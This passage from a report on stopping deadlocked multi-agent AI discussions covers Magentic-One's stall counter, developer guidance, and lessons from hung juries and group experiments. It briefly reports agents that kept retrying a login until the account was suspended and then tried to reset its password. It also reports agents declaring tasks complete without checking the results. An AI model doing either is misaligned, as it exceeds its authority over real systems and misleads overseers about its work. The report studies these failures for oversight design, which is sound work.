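When the task itself is sound, a program can watch for stalled work and change the plan. Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, described an early version. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, directs four others that browse the web, read files, write code and run it. Before each step, the Orchestrator answers five questions:

1. Is the request fully satisfied?
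2. Is the team repeating itself?
3. Is it making progress?
4. Which agent should act next?
5. What should that agent do?

If the team is repeating itself or not making progress, a stall counter goes up by one. The team may continue while the counter is at 2 or below. Suppose the web agent searches for a company's sales report, finds nothing, and repeats the search twice with the same words. If the Orchestrator judges all three steps to be stalled, the counter reaches 3 and the work stops.

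The Orchestrator then writes down what may have gone wrong, what the team has learned and what to try differently. It updates its list of facts and guesses, revises the plan and starts again. The cycle continues until the Orchestrator judges the task complete or the team reaches a limit on time or attempts. The Orchestrator then gives its answer or best guess.

The Orchestrator reads the whole conversation, whereas the deadlock counter of Liu and colleagues compares only answers. The Orchestrator can therefore recognise a new argument as progress, but its count is only as reliable as its judgement. When its counter is full, the result is a new plan rather than a verdict or a fresh panel.

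All the agents clear their memories after each change of plan, which frees them from a bad line of thought but also erases any objection that the Orchestrator didn't write down. A developer who copies this design should have the Orchestrator record unanswered objections along with the facts.

Fourney and colleagues tested the Orchestrator on GAIA, a set of research tasks that require several tools. Replacing it with a simpler version that only chose the next speaker lowered performance by 31%. But the simpler version lacked a plan, progress questions, loop detection and explicit instructions for the other agents, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the stall counter.

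The counter didn't eliminate stalling. When a language model sorted the errors in the system's logs, the most common kind was repeating actions that had already failed, such as the same unsuccessful web search. The next most common was declaring a task complete without checking the result. Both halting errors thus occurred even though the system had a mechanism designed to prevent at least one of them.

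Repeated attempts can also do damage. During development, a configuration mistake stopped the agents from logging in to a test website. They kept trying until the site suspended the account, and then tried to reset its password. Agents that act on real systems can permanently run out of attempts, so a stall counter should allow fewer tries when an action is hard to undo.

A later system, *Magentic-UI* (2025), keeps the progress questions but requires the user's approval for each new plan. The user makes this decision when the agents have evidence that their approach isn't working. The user can also correct the task, which the Orchestrator has no authority to do.

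### What developers now advise

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (April 2026) warns of two ways teams of agents can fail to finish. A critique loop can go back and forth without settling, so the guide recommends limiting the number of passes and planning either to hand the case to a human at the limit or to return the best attempt with a warning. Agents that read and write to a shared store of findings can also keep responding to each other's notes without end.

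Developers can fix some problems of shared work with standard engineering, such as locking a file while one agent edits it. Anthropic treats agents reacting endlessly to each other as a problem of behaviour and says the system needs an explicit way to end the exchange. It lists three options: a time limit, a rule that ends the work after a set number of cycles without new findings, and an agent whose only job is to decide when the shared store contains a good enough answer. Systems designed without any of these tend to run indefinitely or stop at an arbitrary point, when an agent runs out of room for more text.

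The advice comes from experience, and the guide gives no measurements of how well each option works or how many empty cycles to allow. A time budget limits the loss, but it would not have distinguished the nine-day conversation from a useful nine-day project. The failure of the nominal chief executive suggests that a designated decider needs the power to stop the others. It also needs definite criteria, since according to the guide, a checking agent asked only whether work is "good" will approve whatever it receives.

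The rule about new findings depends on what counts as a new finding. In another of Anthropic's August experiments, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws and reviewed one another's reports. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. With Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and it was still finding them at a roughly constant rate when the run ended. A rule to stop only when new findings ended would have correctly let the team continue, while a low fixed limit would have lost most of the results. The two agents that talked for nine days also kept producing new material, but nothing outside the conversation checked whether it was useful. A finding should therefore count only after a separate check has accepted it.

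### What deployed systems can tell us

Developers of working systems mostly keep agents' runs short and rely on human oversight. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed the developers of 86 systems in pilot or full use and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. In 68% of the systems, agents took at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate the results. Developers said they deliberately gave up some capability to keep control.

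These figures show what developers do, but not how well it works. Pan and colleagues didn't audit the systems, their respondents came largely from their own professional networks, and agents have become much more capable since. A ten-step limit may be common because it stops agents at the right time, or because developers couldn't tell when to stop them and chose a small number to be safe.

Incident records have the opposite bias. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 documented production failures, including runaway loops, exhausted budgets and tasks that agents retried without limit. People notice a loop when it causes an unexpected bill, but when a run ends one exchange before another agent would have raised a correct objection, the result looks ordinary and nobody reports it.

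No trace, survey or incident record shows what would have happened if a run had continued. Some conflicts still unresolved after four hours might have ended in a truce in the fifth. Experts who label the end of a ChatDev discussion premature can see that a requirement is missing, but not whether the agents would have met it with more time. Similarly, the log of a run that went on too long doesn't show that stopping earlier would have produced the same result.

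Replaying recorded runs, as Shrivastava did, is harder with open-ended work, because the agents' actions change the files, accounts and people around them. A partial solution is to save a copy of the system whenever the halting rule ends a run, and to let a random sample of those copies continue in isolation. People who don't know which version is which can then compare the results of the stopped and continued runs. If the longer runs are rarely better, the rule is not stopping too early. Fourney and colleagues already started every test from a fresh, isolated copy of the computer, so the technique can be used for work that stays on machines the overseer controls. It can't show how a customer would have answered an email the agents never sent.

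## Evidence from human juries and committees

Courts have dealt with deadlocked discussions for far longer than AI developers have. A jury in an American criminal trial deliberates in private and normally has to reach a unanimous verdict. If the jurors can't agree, the jury is hung and the judge declares a mistrial. The prosecution may then try the case again before new jurors. Researchers usually can't know the correct verdict in a real trial, so jury studies can measure agreement and pressure but rarely accuracy. Experiments with committees can measure accuracy too, because the experimenter can set a problem with a right answer.

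### How often juries hang, and why

*Are Hung Juries A Problem?* (Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues, 2002), a study for the National Center for State Courts, covers records from 30 large urban jurisdictions. On average, 6.2% of jury trials ended in a hung jury, but the rate ranged from 0.1% in one county to 14.8% in Los Angeles. Part of that range reflects different definitions, since some courts count a jury as hung if it fails to agree on even one charge and others only if it agrees on none.

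The researchers then collected questionnaires from judges, lawyers and jurors in 382 serious criminal trials at four courts. About 13% of the juries hung on at least one charge. The table shows how the risk of a hung jury varied with the jurors' first vote.

| First vote | Juries | Hung on at least one charge |
|---|---|---|
| At least 83% on one side | 174 | 3% |
| 64% to 82% on one side | 99 | 16% |
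| Closer to even | 54 | 15% |

The true rates are probably higher, because the first vote is missing for 17 of the 46 hung juries and for a much smaller share of the others. Even so, most juries that started almost evenly divided reached a verdict on every charge. An overseer who ended a discussion because the first vote was almost even would usually stop it too early.

When the first vote leaned one way, the final vote leaned the same way 88% of the time. The AI groups in *Who Convinced Whom?* also usually settled on the opening majority's answer.

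The judges could foresee a deadlock to some extent. Before they knew the outcome, they put the chance of a hung jury at 38% on average for juries that did hang and 19% for those that didn't. They had heard the trial but not the deliberations, so some of the warning signs must have been in the case itself.

Hannaford-Agor and colleagues used answers from judges, lawyers and jurors to assign a main cause to 43 of the 46 hung juries. The main cause was weak evidence in 27 cases, doubts about police testimony in seven, concerns about the fairness of the law in seven, and complexity in two. Conflict between jurors contributed to 13 deadlocks but was never the main cause. No second researcher checked these classifications, so the exact counts are uncertain.

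More discussion can't strengthen weak evidence, so Arizona changed its rules in 1995 to let deadlocked jurors tell the judge which issues divide them. The judge can then allow further evidence or argument. Arizona judges have called this effective, but the study offers no support for that view. No judge in the study reopened a case for evidence, and the four juries that heard extra argument, all in Los Angeles, still hung.

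### What happened after a reported deadlock

Jurors' reports of difficulty were a poor guide to whether they would hang. The study recorded the judge's response to 57 juries that said they were having difficulty, and 24 of those juries still reached a verdict on every charge. An agent's statement that a debate has reached an impasse deserves similar caution. However, a verdict reached after a jury reports difficulty isn't necessarily a better decision than a hung jury.

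Court records from nine counties show that when a hung jury's case went to a new jury, the new jury usually reached a verdict. The counties reported 453 hung juries over three years. More than half of the cases ended in a guilty plea or a dismissal, and about a third went to a new jury. Of those retrials, 69% ended in conviction, 19% in acquittal and 8% in another hung jury.

A fresh jury could therefore usually decide a case that had divided the first one, which gives some support for escalating a stuck debate to fresh agents. But prosecutors chose which cases to retry, and both sides could improve their arguments the second time. The records also can't show whether the second jury was right.

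### The Allen charge

When jurors deadlock, a judge can instruct them to keep deliberating instead of declaring a mistrial. The best-known version of this instruction is the Allen charge, named after an 1896 Supreme Court case and also called the dynamite charge. The judge tells jurors not to give in merely because others disagree, but also asks those in the minority to reconsider because the majority disagrees with them. According to *Boom Goes the Dynamite* (2025), judges were using coercive language to speed up verdicts before the Allen case.

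A juror who changes sides after such an instruction may have been persuaded by the others or may only want the argument to end. Thimsen, Bornstein and Miller (2009), in *The Dynamite Charge*, describe a manslaughter trial in which the jurors reported after four days that they couldn't agree. The judge told them that they might have to return the next day, a Sunday two days before Christmas. The jury convicted the defendant 45 minutes later, and one of the two jurors who had been reluctant to convict later called the process "a joke". But a quick verdict doesn't prove coercion. Thimsen and colleagues acknowledge that the jury in another case may already have been close to agreement.

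Experiments give better evidence of pressure. In *Dynamite Charge* (Kassin, Smith and Tulloch, 1990), 72 mock jurors voted and passed notes in what they believed was a deliberation split three to one. After the third round, half of them received the dynamite charge, which made jurors in the minority more likely to feel coerced and to change their votes.

Smith and Kassin (1993), in *Effects of the Dynamite Charge on the Deliberations of Deadlocked Mock Juries*, found the same effect in 63 mock juries that deliberated as groups. The charge also reduced the pressure majority jurors felt and sped up deliberation in juries that favoured conviction. An alternative that directed jurors back to the evidence had mixed results. Neither experiment shows whether the new votes were more accurate, but the charge contains no evidence about the case and puts pressure on whichever side has fewer votes.

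An Allen-type charge may not break many deadlocks. In the four courts, 10 of the 20 struggling juries that received one reached a verdict on every count, as did 8 of the 16 that received no help. These numbers are too small to rule out a real effect, and judges may have saved the Allen-type charge for the hardest cases.

AI agents respond to similar instructions. When Mansuri and colleagues told agents to defer to the emerging consensus, the agents withheld more dissent. An overseer who tells deadlocked agents to try harder to agree is therefore likely to get agreement because some agents defer, not because they are persuaded. The American Bar Association's model instruction addresses the whole jury instead of the minority. An overseer could do the same by asking every agent to answer the strongest objection to its own position.

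### Unanimity and majority verdicts

Another way to prevent deadlock is to require fewer votes. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found that in American trials in the 1950s, 5.6% of juries hung where verdicts had to be unanimous and 3.1% where a majority was enough. Consistent with this, 18 of the 43 hung juries with a recorded final vote in the later data had only one or two holdouts. Those 18 would have reached a verdict under a ten-to-two rule if the rule changed nothing else about the deliberation.

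But the rule does change how juries deliberate. In the research that Hannaford-Agor and colleagues reviewed, juries that didn't need unanimity deliberated for less time and often stopped once they had enough votes. They were also more likely to organise the discussion around the competing verdicts than to work out together what had happened. Minority jurors had more opportunity to present their arguments when the verdict had to be unanimous. Diamond, Rose and Murphy (2005), in *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement*, used the deliberations of real juries to question the trend towards majority verdicts in civil trials. For criminal trials, *Nonunanimous Aquittals* (2026) notes that the US Constitution requires unanimity to convict, whereas in 2002 Oregon and Louisiana still allowed majority verdicts.

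A majority rule can silence the dissenter in an AAB debate in the same way.

Requiring unanimity makes a dissenter's vote count, but it also gives the other jurors a reason to press the dissenter to agree. After the trials in the four courts, 13% of jurors said they would have reached a different verdict if they had decided alone, and about half of the juries included such a juror. These responses are the closest human counterpart to withheld dissent among AI agents. The figures are rough, because 12% of jurors skipped the question and some may have been thinking of a different charge.

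Among these jurors, those who held out had been more certain at the first vote than those who went along with the verdict (5.7 against 5.1 on a seven-point scale) and thought the defence's case was stronger (4.0 against 3.5). Kalven and Zeisel concluded that one or two jurors rarely hold out to the end unless they had allies at the beginning. The AI agents that Hao and colleagues tested likewise gave up right answers far more often when no peer shared them.

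An overseer who requires unanimity should allow the group to finish without agreeing. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues cite an analysis by William Neilson and Harold Winter, who argue that forcing every jury to convict or acquit would increase the number of mistaken verdicts. In an AI debate, the equivalent of accepting a hung jury is to record the case as unresolved and escalate it.

A dissenter's influence also depends on what the group must do when doubt remains. *A Jury of One* describes mock-jury research in which minorities arguing for acquittal won others over more easily than minorities arguing for conviction. The burden of proof probably helps explain this, since a juror arguing for acquittal only needs to raise a reasonable doubt. In a safety review, an overseer could give a lone objector a similar advantage by making rejection the default.

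### Groups in which nobody starts out right

Dissent can be useful even when the dissenter is wrong. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), groups of three students chose one of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. Candidate C was the best, with seven strengths and three weaknesses, while each of the others had four strengths and six weaknesses. But the experimenters divided the information so that each student knew of three strengths and three weaknesses for C, and four strengths and two weaknesses for each of the others.

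Each student chose a candidate privately, and the experimenters used these choices to form the groups. In another set of groups, every member received all the information from the start. Each group had to decide unanimously.

| Members' choices before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Different candidates, all wrong | 46 | 26% |
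| Different candidates, one of them right | 42 | 62% |
| Members had all the information | 19 | 100% |

The groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 minutes for those that agreed on a wrong candidate. They also mentioned more of the available facts (71% against 54%). As they compared their favourites in more detail, they talked more about C, which made them more likely to notice that C was the best. In one of the groups that agreed from the start, members exchanged no facts. They stated their preferences and chose the candidate they all favoured.

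The benefit of disagreement among members who are all wrong is less certain than the table suggests. The difference between 7% and 26% is barely statistically significant. Stasser and Titus found no such benefit in 1985, possibly because few of their groups disagreed in the way the two researchers had intended. The 62% figure may also be partly due to traits of the members who chose C at the start, because the experimenters couldn't assign that preference at random.

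The experiment shows that ending a debate as soon as agents agree is dangerous when they hold different facts. An overseer should make sure that such agents have shared their facts before accepting their agreement. Early agreement was usually right in Niu and Zhang's system, where every model had read the whole question.

The closest parallel among AI agents comes from the optimisation teams in *From Soliloquy to Agora*, whose members sometimes corrected one another when all had started out wrong. But they debated only when their solutions differed, so we can't tell from their results whether a group that agrees on a mistake would do worse.

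### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

An overseer who wants dissent could assign someone to provide it. Reviews that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite found that a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the group's preferred option, improves group decisions. But in 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared people playing this role with a person who really disagreed, and the real dissenter stimulated more and better solutions than any of three versions of the devil's advocate. The experiment measured the solutions people produced, so it doesn't show that a group with a real dissenter makes a better final decision.

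In Qian's experiment with AI agents, a secretly assigned opponent greatly increased stated disagreement but hardly increased how often agents changed their answers. The experiment had no authentic dissenter for comparison, so Nemeth's result still has not been tested directly in AI agents. Authentic and assigned dissent are also harder to distinguish in AI agents, because every agent follows a prompt. The closest equivalent to an authentic dissenter is an agent that reached a different answer on its own, before anyone told it to object. An overseer who needs a critic could look for such an agent first, perhaps by asking a different model, and assign the role only if none turns up.

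### Where the comparison with people fails

A juror who dissents may face hostility from the others and another day away from home. An AI agent faces neither, yet agents often give way to a majority. Removing these deterrents to dissent may therefore help agents less than it helps people. A secret ballot could help a juror who is afraid to speak up, but most of the models whose private answers Mansuri and colleagues made public showed little hidden dissent.

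Jurors also bring different experiences to a case, whereas copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. A second jury is therefore a more independent check on the first than a second panel of copies would be. An overseer who refers a deadlock to new agents should use a different model where possible, or give the new agents evidence the first group lacked.

A developer can restart a deadlocked AI debate from the same point with different instructions, whereas a court can't send the same jury back both with and without an Allen charge. If the debate is about a question with a known answer, the developer can continue one copy with a request to agree, another with a request for new evidence and a third with no instruction. Repeating this over many questions would show whether each instruction makes the final answers more accurate, which the jury experiments could not show.
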